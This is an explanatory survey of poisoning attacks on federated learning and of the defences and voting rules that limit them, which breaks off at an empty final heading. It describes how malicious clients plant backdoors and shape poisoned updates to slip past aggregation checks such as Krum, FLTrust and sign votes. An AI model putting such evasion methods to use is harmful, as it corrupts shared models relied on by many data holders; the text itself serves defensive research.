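# Voting-based trust estimation as a defence against poisoning in federated learning

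## Federated learning and how clients can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many people or organisations who hold it. Each participant, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves). The server combines the updates into a shared global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it with phones in mind, because photos and typed text are useful for training but often too private to upload. According to *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Google has since used federated learning for next-word prediction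 on its Gboard keyboard, and the Chinese bank WeBank has used it to rate the credit of small firms.

The server never sees the training data, so it cannot check how a client arrived at its update. A malicious client can therefore send an update that damages the global model, an attack known as poisoning. Voting-based trust estimation is one family of defences, in which the server or the clients vote for or against an update or the client that sent it. The vote count determines how much influence that client gets. How well this works depends on what attackers can send and how much honest clients differ from one another.

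### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current global model. Each chosen client starts from that model and makes several passes over its own data, adjusting the parameters after every small batch of examples so as to reduce the model's error. It then reports the result to the server, which takes a weighted average and starts the next round from there. McMahan and colleagues named this procedure federated averaging, or FedAvg. Written in terms of updates, the server computes

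$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $G_{t-1}$ is the global model before the round, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the total across the $K$ clients in the round. A client with twice as many examples as another gets twice the weight.

An example with three clients and one parameter shows the weakness. Suppose the parameter is 1.00 and clients A, B and C each hold 100 examples.

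| Case | A | B | C | Weighted average | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three honest | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.10 | 1.10 |
| C sends an oversized update | +0.10 | +0.12 | −3.00 | −0.93 | 0.07 |
| C sends a small update but reports 800 examples | +0.10 | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.94 |

In the second case, two of the three clients sent updates that would raise the parameter, but it fell by almost a whole unit. C could have moved it any distance by sending a larger update. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that one compromised client can move a plain average anywhere. ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for participants who may behave in any way.) The third case is less obvious because C's update is no bigger than anyone else's, but C has overstated the size of its dataset and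 so holds 80% of the weight. Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) prevent this in *CrowdGuard* by giving every client the same weight. With equal weights, the parameter would still have risen by 0.04 despite C's update of −0.10.

Most software nevertheless uses plain averaging. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, list 14 federated learning platforms from industry and universities, 11 of which have no aggregation rule designed to resist poisoning.

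### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

An attacker who controls a client can poison either its training data or the update it sends. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the client's training examples and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the update itself. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that such an update need not resemble one produced by ordinary training.

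Attackers also have different goals. Some use untargeted poisoning to lower the global model's overall accuracy. Others plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only on inputs that contain a chosen trigger. The usual example is a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign has a certain sticker on it. The trigger can also be a natural feature of the scene, and Rieger and colleagues give the example of a car in front of a striped background.

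Researchers disagree about whether untargeted or targeted poisoning is more serious. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, find untargeted poisoning rather uninteresting because the attacker gains nothing lasting and the server will notice the damage and act on it. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, consider it more serious because it can cripple the whole model. For someone building a defence, how easily the server can detect each attack probably matters more than which is worse. A server with some test data will see a large fall in accuracy, even if it cannot tell who caused it, but it will not see a backdoor this way because only the attacker knows which trigger to test.

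The effect of an attack depends on both where the attacker interferes and what the attacker is trying to achieve. Fang and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with 20 malicious clients out of 100, while the server used Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. The error rate was 11% with no attack, 10% when the malicious clients' data had corrupted labels, and 75% when their updates were manipulated. Corrupted labels did more damage when the server instead took the median of each parameter, raising the error rate from 6% to 16%. Still, the general finding that corrupting data reduces accuracy less than manipulating updates has held up, and *XFED* (2026) treats data poisoning as only minimally effective at reducing accuracy. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) repeats one explanation, that averaging dilutes the poisoned signal.

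Malicious clients can also use data poisoning to plant backdoors. Zhang and colleagues tested a simple backdoor in which these clients add a trigger to some training images and change the labels to match. Averaged over the defences in their benchmark, the trigger worked about 74% of the time on each of two image datasets, and overall accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its level without an attack. Experiments that measured only accuracy are therefore not enough reason to dismiss data poisoning.

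### The attacks that recur in the evidence

Seven attacks recur in tests of defences, and four of them require little or no knowledge of what honest clients are sending.

In a Gaussian noise attack, the malicious client sends random numbers drawn from a normal distribution instead of a real update, to disrupt training. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the attacker needs no information about anyone else. Fang and colleagues instead fit the noise to the spread of all clients' models, which makes the attack much milder.

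In a **sign-flipping** attack, the client reverses the sign of its update, and sometimes enlarges it, to push the global model away from what it should be learning. The attacker needs only the update the client would have sent anyway.

In a scaling attack, also called model replacement, a client trains a model that contains a backdoor and magnifies its update so that the backdoor survives averaging. The attacker has to know or guess how many clients take part and how strongly the server applies their combined update.

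In **label flipping**, the client changes the labels in its own training data and then trains normally. The attacker may want to make the model less accurate in general or to make it mistake one particular class for another. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a handwritten 1 read as a 7. The attacker needs only the client's own data.

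The other three are informed attacks, in which the attacker knows or estimates the honest updates and uses this to keep the poisoned update within or near their normal range.

**"A little is enough" (LIE).** In this attack, described by Baruch and colleagues, the attacker changes many parameters at once, each by little enough to be hidden by the natural variation between clients. The attacker estimates that variation from the malicious clients' own data, assuming that all clients' data come from the same distribution. The attack can be used to stop the model from learning or to plant a backdoor.

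**Min-Max** is an untargeted attack from Shejwalkar and Houmansadr in which the attacker looks for the most harmful update that is no further from the honest updates than they are from one another. It is also called "AGR-agnostic" (AGR is short for aggregation algorithm) because the attacker does not need to know how the server combines updates. The attacker sees the honest updates in the strong version of the attack, and estimates them from clean data on the malicious clients in the weaker version.

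In the **Fang attack**, proposed by Fang and colleagues, the attacker tries to push the global model in the opposite direction to the one it would have taken without the attack, while getting the poisoned updates past a specific aggregation rule. The attacker knows that rule or assumes one, and may know every client's data and model or only those of the malicious clients.

Studies may test an attack of the same name in different ways. Fang and colleagues found that Gaussian noise barely affected the digit models they trained under robust rules. Zhang and colleagues rank it among the most damaging attacks they tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it cut average accuracy across defences from 71% to 50%. The two studies used different noise, which probably explains much of the gap. Papers also disagree about what the LIE attacker knows. Its inventors stress that the attacker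 sees only the malicious clients' data, whereas Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe the attack as relying on full knowledge of the honest updates. Another disagreement is over how well the Fang attack works when the attacker guesses the server's rule wrongly. Its inventors report that it carries over to other rules to varying degrees, but Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say it has no noticeable effect in that case.

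### Why honest clients can look malicious

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every example comes from the same source and none depends on the others. In federated learning, this would be true if each client held a random sample of one common pool. Real clients' data are non-IID because they vary from client to client. For example, a phone contains one person's photos and text written in that person's style, and a large hospital sees different patients from a small one. Clients may differ in which labels they hold, what their examples look like, or how many examples they have and how good those are.

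Experimenters usually simulate the difference in labels between clients with a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of shares that add up to one. They draw a set for each client, for example 60% threes, 25% eights and 15% other digits, and fill the client's dataset to match. A parameter, usually written α, controls how uneven the shares are. With a small α, most clients hold little beyond one or two classes, and as α grows, the shares become more equal. Zhang and colleagues set α to 0.5, and Chen and colleagues set it to 0.9.

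Fang and colleagues instead divide the clients into as many groups as there are classes and send each example to the group that matches its label with probability *p*, which they normally set to 0.5. Skew increases with *p* but decreases with α, so readers need to know which method a paper used to interpret "non-IID, 0.5".

McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging can train a good model even when honest clients have non-IID data. But such data make it harder for a server to tell honest updates from poisoned ones. For example, if a client's data consist almost entirely of sevens, honest training pulls its copy of the model towards recognising sevens, and its update may point well away from everyone else's. A server that compares updates with one another could easily mistake this client for an attacker. If the server excludes the client, the global model loses whatever it could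 learn only from that client's data. A defence's false rejection rate is the share of honest updates that it excludes.

Non-IID data also help an informed attacker, because when honest updates lie far apart, a poisoned update can move further from their centre and still look ordinary. Zhang and colleagues measured this effect on handwritten digits, with clients taking one training step per round. Under the Min-Max attack, average accuracy across defences was 87% with IID data and 28% with non-IID data. Without an attack, the figures were 97% and 94%, so the skew alone lowered accuracy only slightly. Of the 17 defences, only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of around 80% against model poisoning on non-IID data, and it requires the server to have a small clean dataset of its own.

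### The usual threat model

Most work on these defences assumes an honest server, which follows the procedure and tries to train a good model, and one attacker who controls a minority of the clients and can coordinate them. These clients may be real devices that the attacker has broken into or Sybil identities, which are multiple client accounts run by one attacker. Like any client, the attacker receives the global model every round, and it can send any updates it chooses. Coordination makes an attacker stronger but is not essential. *XFED* presents a model-poisoning attack by clients who do not collude.

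Papers differ more in what they assume the attacker knows. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr distinguish four cases, according to whether the attacker can see the honest updates and whether it knows the server's aggregation rule. They concede that an attacker with both has limited practical significance, and use it to study the worst case. Rieger and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every algorithm that the server and clients run and adapts to it. That is sensible for a defence meant to last, since a method that relies on secrecy fails once someone publishes it.

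Chen and colleagues think much of the literature makes the attacker too strong. A malicious client that uses the honest clients' updates would have to wait for the slowest of them to finish, and would risk missing the deadline to submit its own update. Many experiments also make 20% to 50% of clients malicious, or let the same attackers take part in every round, although real servers choose clients at random. They recommend testing with 1% to 10% malicious clients. Under those conditions, several backdoor attacks became weak or erratic, especially on tabular data, but others still worked well on images and text. Tests with the strong attacker are therefore best read as an upper bound on the damage, while tests with the weaker one are closer to what a deployed system should expect.

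Random selection can also give malicious clients a majority in a single round when they are a minority overall, which is a problem for any defence that relies on a majority. If 40 clients out of 100 are malicious and the server draws ten per round, the attacker will hold six or more of the ten places in about 15% of rounds. With ten malicious clients out of 100, this happens in about three rounds in 100,000. Rieger and colleagues therefore assume an honest majority within each round as well as in the whole population. Where the clients themselves vote, the malicious ones drawn for that round also have votes.

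## What a threshold limits and what a vote limits

The main alternative to a vote is to measure each update and limit its influence according to the result. The server might measure the update's length, its distance from the others, or how closely its direction matches a reference. In a vote, each judgement becomes a bounded answer, such as for or against, and the server counts the answers. The two approaches limit different things, so an attack that fails against one may succeed against the other.

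Some limit is essential because one client can move a plain average anywhere. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that this is also true of any weighted average that gives the client a fixed, non-zero weight. The attacker works out what the other clients contribute, subtracts this from the result it wants, and divides the remainder by its own weight.

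### Limiting the size of an update

Norm clipping is the simplest threshold. The norm of an update, written $\lVert\Delta_k\rVert$, is its overall length (the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes). The server sets a maximum $M$ and shrinks any longer update to that length without changing its direction:

$$\tilde{\Delta}_k = \Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert}\right)$$

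If the server then averages $K$ clients with equal weights, each client can move the result by at most $M/K$ compared with sending zero. Together, $f$ malicious clients can move it by at most $fM/K$. This bound fails if the server weights clients by the dataset sizes they report.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested clipping on digits handwritten by 3,383 people. Each round had 30 clients, one of them malicious, and the attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. The attacker knew the limit $M$ and kept its updates within it. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but a limit of 5 stopped it only when the server also added a little random noise. The useful range was therefore narrow, and Sun and colleagues give no method for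 finding it. They also warn that a cleverer attack might succeed within the same limit. In the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, clipping barely reduced the average success rate of targeted data poisoning on handwritten digits, from 77% under plain averaging to 76%.

One practical advantage of clipping is that it could work with secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that some systems use to hide individual updates from the server. Sun and colleagues point out that clients could in principle prove that their updates are short enough without revealing them, although in 2019 researchers were still looking for an efficient way to do this. The other methods in this section, as originally designed, need the server to see each update.

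### Limiting distance from the other clients

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, relies on distance. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $K$ clients are malicious. For each update, it finds the $K-f-2$ other updates closest to it, a set written $N(i)$, and adds up the squared distances:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

The server applies the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. It has to leave the most distant updates out of the sum. Otherwise, one attacker could send a remote update that drags the centre of the whole group away from the honest clients, and a second could send exactly that centre, which always has the lowest total.

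Krum's output is guaranteed to point, on average, in roughly the right direction if $K > 2f + 2$ and the honest updates meet two conditions. They must all come from the same distribution, and they must lie close enough to the ideal update, which is the one a client would compute with unlimited data. The closeness requirement is strict. With ten clients, three of them malicious, the proof requires the typical distance between an honest update and the ideal one to be less than about a ninth of the ideal update's length. With one malicious client out of ten, the limit is about a fifth. Non-IID data break the assumption of a single distribution.

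Another weakness is that Krum limits only total distance, so an attacker can divide that distance among the parameters as it likes. If each of a million parameters varies independently by a typical amount $\sigma$, an honest update will lie about $1{,}000\sigma$ from the ideal one, since distance grows with the square root of the number of parameters. An attacker allowed the same distance could shift a single parameter by $1{,}000\sigma$.

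The coordinate median prevents this by treating each parameter separately. For parameter $j$, the server computes

$$\Delta[j] = \operatorname{median}\left(\Delta_1[j], \ldots, \Delta_K[j]\right)$$

so it sorts the values that clients sent and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two. As Blanchard and colleagues note, the median of a set of numbers always lies between two honest values as long as malicious clients are a minority. Attackers cannot push a parameter outside the honest range, but they can influence where in that range it lands. The range may be wide when clients have different data.

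### Limiting the gain from extra identities

FoolsGold, which *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced, limits what an attacker can gain by running many clients. It uses cosine similarity, a measure of direction that is 1 for two updates pointing the same way, 0 for updates at right angles and −1 for opposites. The server adds up all the updates that client $i$ has sent so far into a history $H_i$, then finds the other client whose history is most similar:

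$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(H_i, H_j)$$

The weight $\alpha_i$ multiplies the client's update. Before computing the weight, the server reduces the similarity between a client and any more suspicious one, so that an honest client does not lose its weight just for resembling a Sybil. The server then divides all the weights by the largest and replaces each with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, cut off at 0 and 1. This pushes the weights towards 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ controls how strongly.

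FoolsGold is almost the reverse of a vote, because it treats agreement between clients as a sign that one person controls them. In one test, it stopped 990 Sybil identities from making a model read 1s as 7s, even though there were only ten honest clients. The attacker would have won a simple vote. The test suited FoolsGold because each digit's data belonged to a single honest client, so the honest updates were naturally different. FoolsGold did worst against a lone attacker, whose updates resemble nobody else's, and in one such test the server wrongly penalised an honest client. It also doesn't limit the size of updates, so a lone attacker can send one as large as it likes. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* recommends combining FoolsGold with a method that can catch a small number of attackers.

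### Ten clients and one parameter

To compare these limits with a vote, suppose ten clients send updates for a single parameter. Seven honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, and three attackers send −50 each. In the sign vote, each client votes to raise or lower the parameter according to the sign of its update.

In a second case, the honest clients disagree. Four send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and the other three send −0.1 each. The three attackers also send −0.1.

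| Rule | Attackers send −50 | Attackers send −0.1 | Limit on the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −14.29 | 0.34 | None |
| Average after clipping to 1.2 | 0.35 | 0.34 | Each moves the result by at most 0.12 |
| Coordinate median | 0.95 | −0.1 | The result stays within the honest range |
| Krum, set for three attackers | 1.0 (tied with 1.1) | −0.1 | Distance, relative to the spread of honest updates |
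| Sign vote | Positive, 7 to 3 | Negative, 6 to 4 | One vote each |

In the first case, the honest clients' average is 1.01. Clipping keeps the result positive, but each attacker still shifts the average as much as the honest client with the largest update, and together the attackers remove about two thirds of the progress. In the sign vote, a value of −50 counts the same as −0.1.

The second case shows the weakness of voting. The attackers' updates are identical to those of three honest clients, so no test of size or distance could pick them out. Without the attackers, the average would be 0.53 and the vote would be 4 to 3 in favour of an increase. The attackers only lower the average to 0.34, but they reverse the vote. Two attackers would have been enough to reverse it, by 5 to 4.

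A vote prevents attackers from gaining influence by sending larger updates, but it also makes close contests easy to swing. Four honest clients sent a large increase and three sent a very small decrease. The average reflects this difference in size, but the vote discards it. The median has the same weakness because its sign normally follows the majority, and it drops from 0.9 to −0.1 when the attackers join. Krum also fails, because each of the six clients that sent −0.1 has five neighbours at distance zero.

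How much a lost vote matters depends on how the server uses it. Some training methods move every parameter by a fixed step in the direction that wins the vote, so a narrow loss does as much harm as a heavy one. Close votes will also be more common when clients have non-IID data, which is when informed attacks are already hardest to detect. A vote is therefore most useful when the honest clients largely agree and the main danger is oversized updates.

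### Votes that rest on a threshold

A voting defence can still depend on a threshold, because many votes come from a similarity or norm test. An attacker who can pass that test will also get past the vote. Zhang and colleagues describe two defences of this kind. In SignGuard, the server discards updates whose norms are too far from the median norm, groups the rest by the signs of their parameters, and keeps the largest group. In FLAME, the server groups updates by cosine similarity to decide which are honest, then clips those to the median norm and adds noise.

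Voting changes who judges an update and how their judgements are combined. This helps if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose each of five judges wrongly accepts a poisoned update 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority will accept it only about 16% of the time. But if all five apply the same test to the same information, they will make the same mistakes, and the majority will still accept it 30% of the time. Voting therefore adds little when every voter applies the same threshold to the same information, but it could add a good deal when clients test a model on different data.

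### Why comparing clients requires an honest majority

When the server judges updates only by comparing them with one another, there is a limit to how well any rule can do. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, measure this with a robustness coefficient, $\kappa^*$. They take the squared distance between a rule's output and the average of the honest updates, and divide it by the variance of the honest updates (their average squared distance from their own average). The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can reach, whatever the attackers send. Smaller is better, and for every rule with a finite coefficient,

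$$K > 2f \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa^* \geq \frac{f}{K-2f}$$

With ten clients, the coefficient must be at least 0.125 for one attacker, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. With five attackers, no rule has a finite coefficient. If five clients send one value and five send another, the server can't tell from the values which five are honest. A vote that the server computes from the updates has the same problem, because it adds no new information.

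Actual rules do worse than this minimum. For ten clients and three attackers, the formulas from Bareilles and colleagues give a coefficient between 1.3 and 10.2 for Krum and between 3 and 7.8 for Multi-Krum, a variant in which the server averages several of the best-scoring updates (seven here). These ranges overlap, so they don't show which rule is safer in this case, although Multi-Krum usually does better in experiments. The coefficient also multiplies the variance of the honest updates, which is another reason non-IID data help attackers.

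### Judging against a trusted reference

The server can escape this limit if it has its own evidence about what an honest update looks like. FLTrust, from Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, uses a small, clean set of training examples called a root dataset. In each round, the server trains on these examples just as a client would, which gives it a reference update $\Delta_0$. Each client's trust score is the cosine similarity between its update and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

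$$T_k = \max\left(0, \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\right)$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of the reference and takes an average weighted by trust:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k T_k} \sum_k T_k \, \frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_k\rVert} \, \Delta_k$$

This limits both the size and direction of updates. No client can contribute an update longer than the reference, and any update that points away from the reference gets no weight. By the formula, the combined update always points at least partly in the direction of the reference if at least one client has a positive score. More attackers cannot change this because they have no influence over the reference. They can only slow progress or push the model sideways.

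In the ten-client example, suppose the server's own update is 1.0. FLTrust then gives 1.0 in both cases, even though the sign vote fails in the second. But it gives no weight to the three honest clients that sent −0.1, a false rejection rate of 43%. With a single parameter, two updates can only agree or disagree completely. Real updates have many parameters, so most scores fall in between.

Cao and colleagues prove that the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible one stays bounded for any number of malicious clients. The proof assumes that the clients' data and the root dataset come from the same distribution, and that the model's error has a simple bowl shape, which neural networks' error does not have. The bound also grows with the number of parameters and shrinks only slowly as the root dataset gets larger, so it may be too loose to be useful for a large model. The experiments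 are more persuasive. When 60% of clients were malicious and used an attack designed against FLTrust, a model for reading handwritten digits had an error rate of 4%, the same as plain averaging without an attack. A root dataset of fewer than 100 examples was enough.

Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, test what an update does instead of where it points. In their method, Bant, the server holds a small trial dataset and measures the model's error on it, $\hat{F}$. (They call this the trial function.) For each client, it calculates how much the error would fall if it applied that client's update alone to the current model $G$:

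$$\theta_k = \hat{F}(G) - \hat{F}(G + \Delta_k)$$

Updates that do not reduce the error have no effect in that round. The others get weights based partly on how much they reduce it and partly on the client's weight in the previous round. Including the previous weight protects honest clients from one unlucky batch of data. The theory requires only one reliably honest participant, and the server can fill that role. The published version, *Bant* (2026), repeats the claim that the method works when most clients are malicious.

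Molodtsov and colleagues compared the two methods on detecting an irregular heartbeat in heart recordings from five hospitals. The trial dataset was 100 recordings from a separate public collection. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of true cases the model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct (1 is perfect).

| Attack | Malicious clients | FLTrust | Bant |
|---|---|---|---|
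| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Label flipping | 60% | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Reversed average of the honest updates | 80% | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| "A little is enough" | 40% | 0.12 | 0.77 |

FLTrust withstood one malicious majority but failed against a larger one, and against a malicious minority using an informed attack. Molodtsov and colleagues conclude that FLTrust depends on an honest majority, which conflicts with Cao and colleagues' results. The server's reference dataset may explain part of the difference. FLTrust can give weight to a reversed average only if the server's own update points away from the honest one, which could happen with a small reference dataset from outside the five hospitals. Bant's results do not cover backdoors, which were not among the five attacks tested. A backdoored update that also improves the model on clean data would reduce the trial error and so receive weight.

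### FLTrust's scores in practice

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) reports the trust scores that FLTrust gave to honest and malicious clients, averaged over 50 rounds. Ten clients with non-IID data trained the last layer of a model that recognises sketches, and the server had a root dataset of 1,000 images. In the backdoor attack, malicious clients added a small pattern to a fifth of their training images and labelled those images as donuts. In the label-flipping attack, they labelled all their circles as donuts.

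| Attack | Malicious clients | Honest score | Malicious score | Malicious share of weight, plain averaging → FLTrust | Attack success, plain averaging → FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 3 of 10 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 34% → 18% | 21.9% → 1.8% |
| Backdoor | 5 of 10 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 50% → 27% | 31.3% → 4.0% |
| Backdoor | 10 of 10 | n/a | 0.25 | 100% → 100% | 54.7% → 50.2% |
| Label flipping | 3 of 10 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 34% → 19% | 12.6% → 0.8% |
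| Label flipping | 5 of 10 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 50% → 40% | 0.6% → 0.6% |

Honest clients scored higher on average, but even they were far from a perfect match with the reference. Malicious clients kept a substantial share of the weight, and every client had a positive score in every round. A vote that accepted any update with a positive score would therefore have accepted all ten clients every time. The useful information here was the size of each score, which a vote would have discarded unless someone had found a better threshold.

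FLTrust reduced the attacks' success proportionally much more than it reduced the attackers' weight. Perifanis and Pavlidis think this is partly because FLTrust makes all updates the same length. With five malicious clients, the backdoor's success rate was still rising slowly when training stopped, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds. When all ten clients were malicious, FLTrust gave almost no protection. Most of their training data was still clean, so their updates largely agreed with the reference even though they contained the backdoor. A trusted reference can therefore protect against a malicious majority in some cases, but only if there are honest updates to combine.

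### What a trusted reference costs

These defences add a modest amount of computing time. FLTrust increased the running time by about 6% in Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments. In the hospital experiments by Molodtsov and colleagues, a round without an attack took about 12% longer with Bant than with undefended training, and about 53% longer with FLTrust.

Getting suitable data is harder. Someone has to collect the examples, label them and make sure no attacker has tampered with them. Cao and colleagues consider this feasible for around 100 examples, and mention that Google had its own employees type on Gboard to create such a dataset. But the examples must also resemble the clients' data. Molodtsov and colleagues object that requiring the server to have a representative sample of all clients' data is unrealistic and undermines the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

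Rassou and Gonzalez (2026) show in *FoggyTrust* that a single reference can protect a model poorly when it has to serve very different clients. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious, and each client drew half its images from one class. FLTrust's accuracy was 53% without an attack but fell to 32% and 33% under two versions of the Fang attack. They then sorted clients with similar data into ten groups and gave each group its own root dataset. This raised accuracy under the two attacks to 48% and 52%, but it did slightly worse than FLTrust against label flipping.

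The improvement required ten times as much trusted data, since each group needed 100 examples of its own. When Rassou and Gonzalez instead split one set of 100 between the groups, accuracy on handwritten digits without an attack fell from 96% to 79%. In a test with wildlife photographs from three African regions, plain averaging beat both FLTrust and the grouped version, even under attack. That test ran for only 200 rounds, but it suggests that a poorly matched reference can do more harm than the attackers. A server that cannot obtain a well-matched reference has to rely on the clients' updates or judgements, so it needs most participating clients to be honest.

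## Voting on each parameter

A server without a trusted reference can prevent oversized updates by having clients vote on each parameter. In the simplest version, each client sends a plus or a minus for every parameter and the server counts them. In other versions, clients rank the parameters or vote on their values. The number of attackers a vote can withstand depends mostly on how often honest clients agree.

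### Counting signs

The basic method is signSGD with majority vote. SGD is short for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. A client takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient, which shows how quickly the model's error would rise as each parameter increased. Ordinary training moves every parameter against its gradient, by an amount proportional to the gradient's size. In signSGD, the client sends only the sign. If $g_k[j]$ is client $k$'s gradient for parameter $j$, one round computes

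$$G_t[j] = G_{t-1}[j] - \eta \, \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \operatorname{sign}(g_k[j])\right)$$

The server sends back the winning sign, and every client moves its copy of the parameter by the same fixed step $\eta$.

Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote Is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, designed this vote for clusters of machines that exchange gradients constantly. A sign takes one bit and an ordinary parameter takes 32, so the vote cuts traffic by a factor of 32 in both directions. Federated learning gets this saving only on uploads. As Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2023) point out in *Every Vote Counts*, a newly selected client has missed earlier rounds, so the server has to send it the full model.

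### Attackers who cannot see the other gradients

Bernstein and colleagues proved that training converges as long as fewer than half of the clients are "blind" attackers. A blind attacker computes a gradient from its own data and can multiply each entry by any number, but must choose the numbers before seeing the gradient. It can therefore enlarge its gradient, randomise the signs or reverse them. Enlarging the gradient has no effect on a sign vote, and reversing the signs does the most damage.

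To see why the limit is one half, let $p$ be the chance that an honest client has the right sign for a parameter, meaning the sign of the gradient over everyone's data. A blind attacker that reverses its sign is right with probability $1-p$, because it makes the same mistakes as an honest client and the reversal corrects them. With $f$ attackers among $K$ clients, the expected share of correct votes is

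$$\left(1-\frac{f}{K}\right)p + \frac{f}{K}(1-p) = \frac{1}{2} + \left(1-\frac{2f}{K}\right)\left(p-\frac{1}{2}\right)$$

This is above one half whenever $p > 1/2$ and $f < K/2$, however noisy the honest gradients are. Attackers do make the vote less reliable, though. Bernstein and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{wrong result for parameter } j) \leq \frac{1}{(1-2f/K)\sqrt{K}\,S_j}$$

where $S_j$ is the signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the true gradient divided by the typical error in one client's estimate of it. If 40% of clients are malicious, the bound is five times what it would be with none, and it would take 25 times as many clients to bring it back down. Over $T$ rounds, this leads to the convergence result

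$$\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{E}\lVert g_t \rVert_1\right]^2 \leq \frac{4}{\sqrt{N}}\left[\frac{\lVert\sigma\rVert_1}{(1-2f/K)\sqrt{K}} + \sqrt{\lVert L\rVert_1 (F_0-F^*)}\right]^2$$

The left side is the average size of the true gradient $g_t$. On the right, $\sigma$ is the noise for a single example, $L$ describes how sharply the error surface curves, $F_0 - F^*$ is the most the error could fall, and $N = T^2$ is the number of examples each client processes. The gradient shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, so training settles, though not necessarily at a good model. Each client must also process $T$ examples in every round, far more than is usual in a long training run.

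The proof requires noise with a single peak, symmetric around the true gradient. Bernstein and colleagues give an example of voting failing without this condition. Suppose a gradient is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its average is 4.1, but it is negative nine times out of ten, so the vote usually moves the parameter the wrong way even when everyone is honest.

In the main robustness test, seven machines trained an image classifier on ImageNet, a large photo collection, and up to three of them reversed their signs. The model still learned with three attackers (43% of the machines), although training was slightly unstable until the step size was reduced. A smaller test on CIFAR-10 compared the vote with Multi-Krum, which can be set for at most two attackers out of seven. Multi-Krum failed completely with more than two, while the vote got worse gradually.

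### Informed attackers

An attacker that knows the true sign never votes for it by accident. Akoun and Meyer (2022) showed in *SignSGD* that this lowers the limit. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, give a fuller argument that covers attackers who see every honest gradient and coordinate their votes. They argue that because the server ignores gradient size, the most harmful thing an attacker can do in a round is vote against the true sign for every parameter.

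The limit follows in two steps. The $K-f$ honest clients cast $(K-f)p$ correct votes on average, and the attackers cast none. The correct side therefore wins on average if

$$(K-f)\,p > \frac{K}{2}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{f}{K} < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

| Chance that an honest client is right ($p$) | Limit on the share of informed attackers | Most attackers among 100 clients |
|---|---|---|
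| 1 | One half | 49 |
| 0.9 | Four ninths | 44 |
| 0.75 | One third | 33 |
| 0.6 | One sixth | 16 |
| 0.55 | One eleventh | 9 |

The common claim that a majority vote tolerates just under half of the clients being malicious therefore holds against informed attackers only if honest clients never make mistakes.

Even below the limit, the vote can be wrong by chance. With 100 clients, 25 informed attackers and $p = 0.75$, about 56 votes are correct on average, but there is about a 4% chance that fewer than 50 are correct if honest clients' errors are independent. With 33 attackers, the average is barely above 50 and the result is close to a coin toss. Mengoli and colleagues give a conservative upper bound on the chance of failure, which is 30% with 25 attackers and falls to 9.5% with 1,000 clients and the same proportions.

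### What noise and non-IID data do to the limit

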